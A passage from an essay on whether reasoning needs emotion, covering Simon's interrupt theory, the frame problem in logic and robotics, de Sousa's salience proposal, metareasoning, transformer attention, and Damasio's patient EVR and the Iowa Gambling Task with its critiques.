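Simon's theory explains why people become less emotional about a task as they get better at it. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, while a practised one can do both and is seldom interrupted. But Simon conceded in a footnote that the theory probably does not cover intense aesthetic emotion, such as a listener may feel at a concert, because that arousal does not come from an interruption. So it offers little support for Poincaré's view that beauty brings ideas to a mathematician's notice. His idea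 on the omnibus at Coutances came to him in the middle of other business, but it was not urgent and he carried on with his conversation.

The need for interrupts also depends on the environment. Simon wrote that a queue is good enough in a mild environment. A theorem prover's environment is very mild, since its axioms stay the same while it searches and nothing attacks it. Simon's argument is about creatures with one body in a dangerous world, so it does not extend to reasoning in general.

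### Sloman on side effects

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) grouped Simon's theory with others that treat emotions as disturbances accompanying interruptions and clashes between goals. The group also included the theory in Sloman and Croucher's *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), which described how satisfying or violating one motive, even in imagination, can disturb processes that serve other motives. Many readers took the paper to mean that intelligence requires emotion. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), Sloman complained that they had misread it.

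The original argument was about robots with limited resources in a fast-changing world. Such a robot needs an alarm that can detect an urgent need and redirect everything else at once. The alarm has to be fairly crude to be fast, so it will sometimes interrupt work that should have continued. The robot can therefore get into something like a panic. This does not show that it needs to panic, because the panic may be only a side effect of the alarm, as noise is of a car's engine.

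Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, describes a real case of a stupid alarm. In 2018 an experimental Uber self-driving car approached a woman wheeling her bicycle across a road, and at the last second its software called for emergency braking. Uber had disabled that function because it was unreliable and might stop the car for a plastic bag. The human supervisor was distracted, and the car killed the woman. Like Rudner's scientist, the engineers had to weigh two possible mistakes, in this case braking needlessly and failing to brake. Better sensors and a better weighing of those mistakes might have saved her, and neither is obviously an emotion.

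Sloman also thought that people who call emotion necessary for intelligence often rely on an ambiguity in the word "emotion". If it covers every preference, including a general preference for saving effort, the claim is a truism, because nobody can choose between options without preferring one. If it means the kind of disruption that a stampeding herd produces, the claim is false, because such states often interfere with sensible decisions. He made a similar complaint about a famous inference from patients with brain injuries.

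Sloman's logic is sound, but his disagreement with Simon is partly verbal. Simon used "emotion" for the interrupt itself, so in his sense a robot in a dangerous place does need emotion. Sloman used it for states that the alarm makes possible. They agree that the robot needs an alarm, and therefore some ranking of what is urgent. Sloman also pointed out that many emotions are not brief interruptions. Grief and jealousy can lie dormant for long periods, and he put fascination with a mathematical problem in the same class. Such a fascination could direct a mathematician's thinking for years, which a theory of sudden interruptions does little to explain.

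### The frame problem in logic

An alarm is useful only if it responds to the right things, and AI researchers found it surprisingly hard to tell a machine which things matter. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered an early form of this problem in 1969, when they were using logic to describe how actions change the world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules. Painting an object a colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Suppose someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. The rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour.

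The obvious remedy is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms.

It would be better to have one general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they changed. Ordinary logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion, whereas new evidence may require removing one. For example, someone who learns that the mover dropped the object into a pot of paint should withdraw the conclusion that its colour stayed the same.

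Researchers therefore built logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, but the early ones went wrong in odd ways. In a puzzle that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A logic that only minimizes unexplained changes allows the natural story, in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. It also allows one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim survives, because that story contains no more exceptions to the general rule that things stay as they are.

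Raymond Reiter's solution, from 1991, was to write one rule for each property, covering everything that can change it. The rule for colour would be:

An object has colour c after an action if and only if the action painted it c, or it already had colour c and the action did not paint it another colour.

The 1,000 properties now need about 1,000 rules. If dropping things into paint matters, the rule for colour can include it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

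The solution assumes that somebody has picked sensible properties to describe. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made fun of this by defining a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Goodman's "grue" causes the same problem for learning from experience. According to Seager, Hayes replied that AI researchers were looking for a notation, not content. That is a fair answer from an engineer, but a person still has to choose what is worth describing.

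### Dennett's robots and the general problem

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated a wider version of the problem with a story about a robot called R1. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not consider that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

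Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) summarises the rest of Dennett's story. The designers' next robot tries to work out everything that would follow from pulling the wagon, and is still doing so when the bomb goes off. They design a third robot to ignore the implications that don't matter, but it is still identifying the thousands of things to ignore when the bomb explodes.

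Reiter's rules would not save these robots. With the right rule for position, a robot can deduce that the bomb will move, but only if it considers the question. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, called the philosophers' versions only superficially related to the original. He had a point, because a compact way to write down what actions leave unchanged does not settle what a robot should think about. The wider problem is real even if its name is borrowed. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defined it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context.

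The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard to show how quickly context becomes relevant. The robot should update its record of where the cup is, and it can save time by leaving its other records alone. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. There is also no fixed list of what matters about moving a cup. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, that the shelf under the cup is now exposed.

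The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that even if a designer listed the relevant facts for each context, the robot would first have to recognise which context it was in. It could do that only by picking out relevant features, whose relevance depends on some wider context, so the rules would need further rules without end. Fodor added that there is no limit in advance to what might be relevant. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone must first realise that those are the things to look up.

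One answer is that people also overlook things, so a robot needs only to do about as well as they do. This lowers the standard without showing how to meet it. Fodor called the problem of knowing when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". Simon's stopping rules roughly solve it, but a robot that stops after ten seconds can still spend all that time on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls.

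### De Sousa's proposal

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions solve this problem. A thinker has to avoid recalling irrelevant facts, but seems unable to tell that a fact is irrelevant without first recalling it. De Sousa observed that neither a God who was aware of every truth nor an ant, which is built to respond to only a few things, would have this problem, but humans do because their knowledge falls between the two. "No logic determines salience", he wrote, and he suggested that emotions determine it instead, by limiting the information people take in, the inferences they draw and the options they consider.

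Milona's *What “Values” Are Emotions About?* applies this to an employee deciding whether to take time off next month for a family holiday. Each choice has countless possible consequences. But the employee fears the boss's reaction and is enthusiastic about time with the family. These emotions draw the employee's attention to two of the many considerations, which the employee can then weigh to reach a decision.

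De Sousa thought that people acquire most of their emotional responses from "paradigm scenarios", everyday situations in which small children learn what fear or anger is typically about and how people respond when they feel it. Stories and art later refine these lessons. People can therefore learn to feel emotions about things they have no innate response to. In Seager's example, a red light on the instrument panel instantly terrifies a pilot.

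He also compared emotion to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Fodor explained such cases by saying perception is "encapsulated", or sealed off from the rest of what a person knows. De Sousa suggested that emotions temporarily imitate this encapsulation. A frightened person is in some ways like the ant, with only a few things to consider.

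Majeed concludes in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* that emotions do not have to be sealed off from a person's beliefs to direct attention. On his account, an emotion makes something salient because it feels good or bad and so presents the thing as good or bad. It can do that whether or not the person's beliefs helped cause it. Some fear responses bypass the cortex, the outer part of the brain, while others pass through it and draw on what the person knows, but both kinds direct attention.

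Being sealed off does make an emotion faster, which may matter to a hiker about to step on a snake. But it would probably have harmed Dennett's robot, which needed to remember the ways out and that bombs are hard to defuse. For Majeed, the chief benefit is that the person's other beliefs cannot overrule the emotion. He imagines an aesthete who believes in appreciating beauty wherever she can. In a dark alley she might prefer to contemplate a streetlamp's reflection on the wet pavement, but an unfamiliar noise frightens her, and she attends to the noise whatever she believes about the good life. For the same reason, other people stay afraid of a neighbour's dog that they know to be harmless.

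Majeed's case is convincing, and it makes emotion look less special. If fear can draw on what a person knows and still narrow down what she considers, then consulting knowledge is not always too slow, and a process without feeling might do the narrowing too.

### How an emotion finds the relevant thing

De Sousa's proposal has a more basic difficulty. Before fear can be directed at the bomb, something must already have registered that the bomb matters, and registering what matters was the original problem. Seager, who is sympathetic to the proposal, calls it "a big assumption" that emotions point to what is really relevant.

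One of Seager's own examples, taken from the Darwin Awards, a website that collects foolish deaths, shows the difficulty. A man was cleaning a petrol tanker by filling it with water to force out the flammable vapour. It was too dark inside to see the water level, so he lit a cigarette lighter. Seager thinks de Sousa's theory helps to explain such lapses, because emotions, like perceptions, are quick and work with limited information. But fear would have stopped the man only if the dark tank had reminded him of the vapour, or if training had made him afraid of any flame near a tanker. In the first case, he would have needed to notice the relevant fact before he felt the fear. In the second, his training, rather than the fear itself, would have singled out the flame as relevant.

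Seager extends de Sousa's account to explain where the right responses come from. In his view, emotions make things look threatening, attractive or unfair, although no such properties appear in physics. These appearances are projections, but not arbitrary ones, because they correspond to what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, the things an environment offers an animal for good or ill, as firm ground affords walking. An animal whose emotions respond to the wrong things tends not to survive, so natural selection keeps the appearances roughly in line with what matters to the animal. Majeed similarly holds that biological and cultural evolution have favoured emotional biases that succeed reasonably often.

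This stops the regress for familiar dangers. Nobody has to work out that snakes are relevant if ancestors who ignored snakes left fewer descendants. It helps much less with new situations, which are the hard part of the general problem. Neither evolution nor childhood has prepared anyone for a battery and a bomb on the same wagon, yet most people who hear Dennett's story see at once what R1 overlooked. They seem to rely on their knowledge of how objects move. They may also feel alarm, but the alarm is more likely to result from seeing the danger than to reveal it.

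If emotions respond to the right things because of a long history of selection and learning, as the evolutionary answer holds, a ranking with a similar history might do as well without any feeling. Vampire's learned clause scores came from such a history on a small scale.

Milona finds another gap. Suppose fear only presents the boss's annoyance as fitting to fear, and enthusiasm only presents the holiday as fitting to be enthusiastic about. The employee still has to work out how much the fitting fear should count against the fitting enthusiasm. Any number of considerations could bear on that, so the frame problem arises again. Milona concludes that emotions must instead present people with reasons to act, which differ in weight and can therefore be compared. If he is right, emotions can help people choose between options as well as narrow them down. But the weights they present are often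 wrong, as when someone is afraid of a harmless dog.

### The value of further thought

Decision theory begins with a common scale for comparing things as different as the boss's annoyance and a week at the seaside. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used such a scale to decide what a machine should think about. They treated each step of thinking as an action like any other, with an expected benefit to be weighed against the time it would take.

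Suppose the best option found so far is worth 10, and there is a probability of 0.2 that further thought will reveal one worth 16. If the search fails, the machine still has the option worth 10. The expected gain from thinking is therefore

0.2 × (16 − 10) = 1.2.

The machine should go on thinking if the cost, in time or anything else, is below 1.2, and otherwise it should act.

On this approach a thought that could not change the decision is worth nothing, however true its conclusion. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella gains nothing by deducing that it is raining or the moon is green. A version of Dennett's robot shows how the method separates useful questions from useless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that rescuing the battery by pulling the wagon is worth 10, that carrying the battery out by hand is slower and worth 8, and that pulling out the bomb as well would cost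 the robot 100. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bomb is on the wagon, pulling the wagon has an expected worth of

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.

This is more than 8, so without further thought it would pull. If it looked first, it could pull the wagon when that was safe and carry the battery otherwise, which would be worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 8 = 9.98.

Looking therefore has an expected gain of 1.08, while working out whether the walls would change colour has an expected gain of 0. The robot should look if a glance would lose it less than 1.08, and it should ignore the walls.

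Calculating the value of every possible thought would itself take too long, so Russell and Wefald relied on approximations, such as treating each piece of thinking as if it were the last before acting. Even with approximations, the robot can calculate the value of checking the wagon only if it has thought of checking it. R1 had the relevant fact in memory but never thought to check the wagon. The method can rank questions, but something else has to suggest them. De Sousa's proposal about emotions has the same weakness, so neither proposal fully solves the general problem.

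The method does refute the claim that a robot without emotions would deliberate forever over where to buy a loaf. A robot using the method would stop once the expected gain from more thought was no longer worth the time and effort it would take.

The machine needs a scale of worth. The figures 10 and 16 must be in the same units as the cost of thinking, because the machine compares the expected gain with that cost. If the two options were worth 1 and 1.6, the expected gain would be only 0.12, and a thought that cost 0.5 would no longer be worthwhile. A machine that ranked all outcomes as equally good would always get a difference of 0 in the formula, so it would have no reason to think about anything. This strongly supports the view that an agent needs a valuation to choose its thoughts sensibly, but not the view that the valuation must be a feeling, or a judgement that the agent could state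 and defend. A designer can supply the figures, or a program can learn them from experience.

### Whether attention is valuation

Simon and de Sousa treated emotion as something that directs attention. But attention may itself be a kind of valuing, in which case anyone who attends to anything is already valuing something. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl comes close to this view in *Structuring Mind* (2017), where he describes attention as ordering the parts of one's mental life by priority. A listener who concentrates on the piano in a jazz trio still hears the bass, but the piano has priority.

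A loud bang makes it hard to equate priority with value, because it takes priority even when the hearer neither wants it nor thinks it worth hearing. Someone who knows that the neighbours are letting off fireworks, and would rather read a book, still looks up at the next explosion. People evolved this reflex because loud noises often mean danger, and Simon included them among stimuli that warn of it. But the reflex itself responds to how sudden and intense the sound is, so it gives the bang priority without ranking it as better or worse than the book.

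Past rewards can also change what catches people's attention. In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis (2011) first had people search a screen for a red or green circle among circles of other colours. Correct answers earned money, usually more for one of the two colours than for the other. The experimenters then stopped the payments and asked participants to find the one shape that differed from the rest, regardless of colour. Participants were slower when one of the other shapes had the colour that used to bring the larger reward. That shape still drew their attention, even though it did not stand out physically.

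Some psychologists wondered whether the money mattered, because people tend to keep noticing whatever they have recently practised looking for. Li Sha and Yuhong Jiang (2016) used a variant of the experiment and found no sign that the effect depended on reward. Anderson and Mark Halpern (2017) then repeated the original design with a larger sample. Colours that had brought high rewards distracted people more than colours that had brought low ones, and training without rewards produced no such distraction.

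So a past valuation can direct attention even when it is no longer useful. The people in the experiment presumably did not judge that the red circle was still worth looking at, since they had every reason to ignore it, but it drew their attention anyway. This is good evidence against treating attention as a judgement of worth. Together with the example of the bang, it suggests that attention depends on valuation but also on intensity, suddenness and the task in hand.

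### "Attention" in a transformer

The word "attention" also names a component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models such as GPT-4o. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer. For each word or piece of a word in a text, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The value is the information that the word will pass on, and the term has no evaluative meaning here.

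To process a word, the network compares the word's query with the keys of the words it can draw on, giving each of them a score. A word with score s has a weight of e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all those words. For example, if only three earlier words counted when the network processed "it" in "The cup broke because it was thin", with scores of 2 for "cup", 1 for "broke" and 0 for "because", their weights would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The network multiplies each word's value list by its weight, adds the results, and uses the total in the next stage of processing.

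"Attention" here is therefore a weighted average. The weights order the words by influence. In "The film was not good", a network may give "not" a large weight because it reverses the meaning of "good", without treating "not" as better than the other words. A model also computes many such averages side by side, often with different weights, so it need not have a single order of priority like the one Watzl describes. Transformers would work the same way if Vaswani and colleagues had called the component "weighted mixing", so the name is not evidence for or against their valuing anything. A system made of weighted averages might still rank its options and act on the ranking.

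Transformers matter to the frame problem for a different reason. Seager argued that machines lacked a sense of relevance, and his examples included GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that gave 50,000 as the solution to x + 40,000 = 100,000. Newer models do such sums easily. They can also usually say what happens to a spoon when someone moves the cup it is in, although nobody gave them a rule about spoons. They learned which words bear on which from a very large amount of text. Training adjusted their weights, including those that produce the attention scores, to reduce errors in predicting the next word. Dreyfus objected to rules that a programmer writes out in advance, which these models do not depend on. They still sometimes overlook relevant facts, as people do.

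## From 1985: patients who lost emotion and kept their intelligence

If de Sousa is right that emotions pick out what is relevant, someone who lost much of their emotion but none of their intelligence should answer other people's questions well but struggle to decide what to consider and when to stop. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a man, EVR, who seemed to fit this prediction. He later became famous as "Elliot" in Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994).

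### The case of EVR

EVR had been a successful accountant, a husband and a father. In his thirties, doctors found a brain tumour the size of a small orange. It lay above the nasal cavities and pressed on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the brain tissue it had damaged. He lost much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower, inner part of the front of the brain) on both sides, and the damage went deeper on the right. The areas that control movement and language were intact.

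EVR recovered physically, and his IQ was in the superior range. His memory, attention, language and arithmetic were normal or better. Damasio expected him to fail at least the tests that usually detect frontal damage. In one of these, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the examiner changes the rule. He had no trouble with it. He also did well at estimating quantities that hardly anyone knows, such as the number of giraffes in New York City.

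At work, however, he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date, size or relevance. Or he would start sorting, come across an interesting document and read it for the rest of the day. He lost that job and then others. He ignored his friends' advice, went into business with a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. He divorced, remarried and divorced again. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review, quotes the original report's description of how he went through each restaurant's seating plan and menu.

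He still knew how people behave. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver gave him problems from personal life, such as what a person who has broken a spouse's flowerpot could do to keep the spouse from getting angry. EVR thought of as many sensible options as other people did, foresaw consequences better than they did, and scored well on moral reasoning. At the end of one session, he had produced plenty of workable options and seemed pleased with them, but he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

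Most of Saver's tasks did not require EVR to choose between options. Damasio suspected that EVR failed at choosing because, without emotion, he could not give different options different values, which left his choices "hopelessly flat". That can't be the whole explanation, because a man who finds all the restaurants equally good can pick one at random and go to dinner. By Russell and Wefald's method of valuing thought, he would gain nothing by thinking further. But EVR kept looking for a difference, and he does not seem to have treated the hours he was losing as a reason to stop.

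### How much emotion he had lost

In Damasio's third chapter, EVR is quietly funny and occasionally flares up in anger, which passes in moments. He also finds some documents so captivating that he abandons his work for them, so he still has preferences from minute to minute. Popular retellings often give him no emotions at all, a version Damasio encouraged with an introduction about "the coolest, least emotional, intelligent human being one might imagine".

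EVR's loss of emotion was still real. He described the ruin of his life like a spectator, and Damasio felt he suffered more from hearing the story than EVR did from telling it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, EVR said such subjects had once stirred strong feelings in him and no longer did.

Damasio's group found a similar pattern in other people with ventromedial damage by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. These patients responded normally to loud noises but not to pictures of mutilation or social catastrophe, which drew a response from both healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain (Damasio, 1996, *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*).

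In *Descartes' Error* Damasio wrote that he had seen twelve patients with damage like EVR's, and that all of them had flat emotion and made bad decisions. This suggests a link, but the injury could have caused the two problems separately, so it doesn't show that good decisions need emotion. Sloman made this kind of objection to inferring from brain injuries that emotion is necessary. The skin-conductance study has a further weakness. It included only ventromedial patients who already made bad decisions in daily life, so it could not show whether patients with the same damage who decide well respond to the pictures.

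Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in a review of ventromedial injuries, describe patients before EVR whose personality and judgement changed drastically, although standard tests found little or no loss of intellect. Blumer and Benson proposed the name "pseudopsychopathy" for the condition in 1975. Damasio added a theory of how emotion and decision might be connected.

### Somatic markers

He called the theory the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose a woman once lost money to a business partner who was vague about the accounts, and her stomach tightened and her heart raced when she found out. According to the hypothesis, her ventromedial cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state. It did not have to store the state itself, because the body can produce it again.

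Years later a charming stranger offers her a partnership and is vague about the accounts. The link brings back something like the old bodily state before she has worked out any consequences, and this marks the offer as bad. She may notice it as unease, which acts as an alarm, or it may work without her noticing, by making the offer less attractive or directing her attention to the risk. Either way she can reject the offer quickly or consider fewer alternatives. A good experience would have left a marker that favours the offer.

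In Damasio's theory, the signal need not travel through the body. He distinguished a "body loop", in which the heart and gut change and the brain registers the change, from an "as if" loop, in which the brain produces the same pattern without the bodily change. He thought the "as if" loop might be more common. Having two loops makes the theory harder to refute. If people whose brains received little feedback from their bodies still chose well, the body loop would look unnecessary, but a defender could say that they were using the "as if" loop.

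The hypothesis gives de Sousa's proposal a mechanism in the brain, and it is more modest than people often assume. Damasio thought that markers help reasoning rather than replace it, by cutting the options down to few enough that a person can compare their pros and cons. He also thought that markers can work without being felt, and he wrote that many daily decisions proceed without feelings. An unfelt signal that favours one option over another is a valuation but not a value judgement, and many people would hesitate to call it an emotion.

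If the ventromedial cortex no longer supplies the markers, all options begin nearly equal and the person has to reason through every one. Damasio thought this explained why such patients are often slow to decide, and he saw their impulsive choices as a related pattern.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Ordinary tests did not detect the problem, so Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game that would. A player receives $2,000 in play money and chooses cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card wins the player some money, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know the penalties in advance, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

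| Over ten cards | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnings | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | 10 × $50 = $500 | 10 × $50 = $500 |
| Penalties | $1,250, in five parts | $1,250, all at once | $250, in smaller parts | $250, in fewer, larger parts |
| Net result | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

The decks with the bigger prizes therefore lose $25 a card on average, and the others gain $25.

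The first study compared 44 healthy people with six ventromedial patients. The healthy players tried all the decks, then gradually moved to C and D, settling on them by about halfway. The patients kept drawing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. This was the first time a laboratory test had reproduced something like their trouble in daily life.

In a later study the researchers measured skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to sweat in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this response grew as the game went on. The patients responded normally when they lost money, but they had no such response beforehand to warn them of the next loss.

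Damasio considered two explanations of the sweating. It could be a marker that steers players away from the bad decks, or players could be nervous because they had worked out which decks were bad. He preferred the first, partly because of a study his group was about to publish, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997). The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten to ask players what they knew and felt about it. They concluded that an unconscious bias guides players to the good decks before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without such a bias may not be enough to make them choose well.

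### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that players knew more than they had volunteered. The players had been asked, "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game," which is vague, and people may keep a tentative hunch to themselves. Maia and McClelland stopped the game at the same points but asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and say which deck they would choose if they had to stay with it.

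Maia and McClelland also changed the standard for a good choice. They counted a choice as good if the deck was one of the best two in that player's own experience so far. They did this because the order of the cards is fixed and decks A and B produce the best results early in the game, so a player who prefers them at that stage is following the evidence.

At every stop, most players could identify one of those two decks, and they did so more reliably than they chose well. Apart from a few early picks that looked like luck and one student who seemed to choose at random, only one player ever chose well without giving estimates that justified the choice, and she had explained in words what was wrong with the other decks. Another 20 students answered the original vague questions, with results similar to those of the Iowa study. Maia and McClelland added that the Iowa study's evidence that players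 chose well before having even a hunch had never reached statistical significance.

If players know this much, the second explanation of the sweating becomes much more likely. Another result suggests that the sweating may not track bad decks at all. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable outcomes. Tomb and colleagues altered the game so that the good decks varied most, and players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, which they clearly preferred. The Iowa group replied that the response might signal something attractive in one game and something threatening in the other. But then players could not choose a deck from the sweating alone and would need some further signal.

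Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, objected that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They restated their theory as an account of what lies between knowing and doing, whether or not it is conscious. This is a retreat from the most striking claim of 1997, but it fits the odd fact that some patients could say correctly which decks were bad and drew from them anyway. Their behaviour is consistent with Hume's view that knowing where each choice leads doesn't by itself move a person to act.

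### Reordering the cards

A simpler explanation is that patients stay with the bad decks because they have trouble giving up a good first opinion of them. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first nine cards before the $1,250 penalty comes, so a player is $900 ahead before seeing any reason to avoid it. To do well, the player then has to change their mind about the deck.

Patients with this kind of damage find such reversals hard even in simple tasks. In an experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients saw one of two patterns on a screen and gained a point by touching the first or by leaving the second alone. Once they had learned this, the experimenters reversed the rule. The patients could report the change, but they kept responding in the old way.

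Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested whether this accounts for the Iowa result. They kept the decks but changed the order of the cards so the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. For example, if the $1,250 penalty came on the first card, the player would immediately be down $1,150. With the new order, the ventromedial patients did about as well as healthy players.

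This is strong evidence that the patients could learn from losses and avoid bad decks, and it counts against the Iowa group's description of them as blind to the future. As Maia and McClelland pointed out, players win or lose on each card as soon as they turn it, so someone who cared only about the next card would still have reason to avoid the bad decks.

The Iowa group had tried a version with the penalties first and the rewards later, and the patients still preferred the bad decks, according to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a 2025 review. The group took this as support for its view. But if the good decks start with penalties, patients who can't revise a bad first impression would avoid them.

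Fellows and Farah also found that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, impaired play in the original game, although the Iowa group's own dorsolateral patients had played well. Trouble with reversals did not explain the impairment. So a poor score can have several causes, some of which may have little to do with emotion. This matters for the theory because most of the evidence for somatic markers comes from this one game, as Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence observed in a critical review.

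The evidence counts heavily against the bodily part of Damasio's hypothesis, but the idea that the patients have a fault in valuation has held up better. Someone who keeps choosing from a deck that has started to lose, even though they can say it is losing, is acting on an out-of-date ranking of the decks, which differs from the one they would give if asked.

### Twenty rounds with a coin

If fear of loss improves people's choices in some games, it should worsen them in others. Damasio described a patient with ventromedial damage who drove across a patch of ice where other drivers had panicked, braked and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was a mistake, stayed calm and did not brake.

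Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, turned this idea into an experiment. Each player started with $20 and could invest $1 in each of 20 rounds. The experimenter then tossed a coin. Heads lost the dollar, and tails brought $2.50. Investing was worth

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25

on average, against the $1 a player kept by refusing. Someone who invested every time had only about a 13 per cent chance of ending up with less than $20.

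Fifteen of the patients had damage in areas involved in emotion: the amygdala, the areas that register the state of the body, or the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the area EVR lost. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. Another seven patients had dorsolateral damage.

| | Emotion-related damage (15) | Other damage (7) | Healthy players (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 60.7% | 57.6% |
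| After losing the previous round | 85.2% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| After winning the previous round | 84.0% | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $20.07 | $22.80 |

All three groups began by investing often. The healthy players and the dorsolateral patients invested less often as the game went on, especially after a loss, although the odds had not changed. The patients with emotion-related damage kept investing often.

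Their advantage in the final amounts was partly luck. Each investment gained 25 cents on average, so with average luck their rate of investing would have left them with about $24.20 and the healthy players with about $22.90. The dorsolateral patients, who were unlucky, would have had about $23. The groups still differed greatly in how often they invested, particularly after losses, though the study was small.

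These patients do not necessarily reason better. Continuing to take risks after losses makes money when the odds are favourable, as they were here, but ruins a player who keeps drawing from deck A. The experimenters had also explained the odds, so nobody had to learn from experience whether investing was wise. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* later found a similar benefit in other choices. It compared 17 patients with 33 healthy people, but only one of the patients had damage on both sides of the brain, as EVR did.

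So emotion can lead people away from the option they have most reason to choose, even when the calculation is easy. Anyone who thinks good reasoning always needs emotion has to explain why people with less emotion did better at this task.

### Puzzles and open-ended decisions

In the tests that EVR passed, somebody else chose the question, decided what counted as an answer, and ended the session. At the office, he had to do these things himself. He could probably have sorted the papers perfectly if his employer had told him to sort them by date.

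A New York stockbroker whom the neurologist Richard Brickner studied in 1932 showed the same contrast. After losing large parts of both frontal lobes to a tumour and surgery, he could still calculate and play a good game of checkers. He made plans to return to his profession but never carried out even the simplest of them.

These cases are strong evidence against the claim that all reasoning needs normal emotion. Although his feelings were much reduced, EVR followed rules, noticed when they changed, estimated unknown quantities and thought through moral dilemmas. These cases don't prove that a person with no emotion could do this, because EVR still had some. He cooperated with hours of testing, so something must have motivated him to continue.

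The cases support a narrower claim, that people need a working system of valuation to run their lives. *Economic and social values in the brain* describes both EVR and Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his skull in 1848, as impaired in decisions about value. Gage's doctor reported that Gage would not accept $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed. This was a strong preference, but far out of proportion to what the pebbles were worth. A person needs a ranking of values that fits their circumstances, not just any ranking.

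In mathematical research, checking a proof is like the card test, because it has a fixed question and a definite end. Choosing a problem worth ten years of work, or deciding that an approach has failed, is more like choosing how to sort the papers at the office. EVR's results show that a person can lose much of their emotion and still pass tests of logic, but his tests did not require the kind of choice that Poincaré and Hadamard attributed to the sense of beauty.

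Damasio also thought that people probably never acquire their strategies of reasoning without guidance from emotion, even if an adult can afterwards use some of them with little feeling. Patients whose brain damage came in adulthood cannot test this claim. EVR, for example, grew up with ordinary emotions and learned to reason long before his tumour. A patient whom Ackerly and Benton described in 1948 had suffered frontal damage around birth. He was not stupid and knew a great deal about makes of car, but reward and punishment hardly seemed to affect him, and he never learned to behave normally with other people or to hold a job. This fits Damasio's view, but one of the patient's frontal lobes was missing and the other was little more than a hollow cavity, so his difficulties may have had many causes besides a lack of emotion.

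### From human brains to other minds

Even if every human needed somatic markers to make sensible decisions, it would not follow that every possible mind does, just as bats can fly without the feathers that birds need. Damasio supposed that evolution first produced a way of telling good responses from bad ones in matters of survival, and that the brain later used the same machinery for friendships, careers and abstract topics. On this account, human decisions depend on bodily signals because our ancestors already had that machinery.

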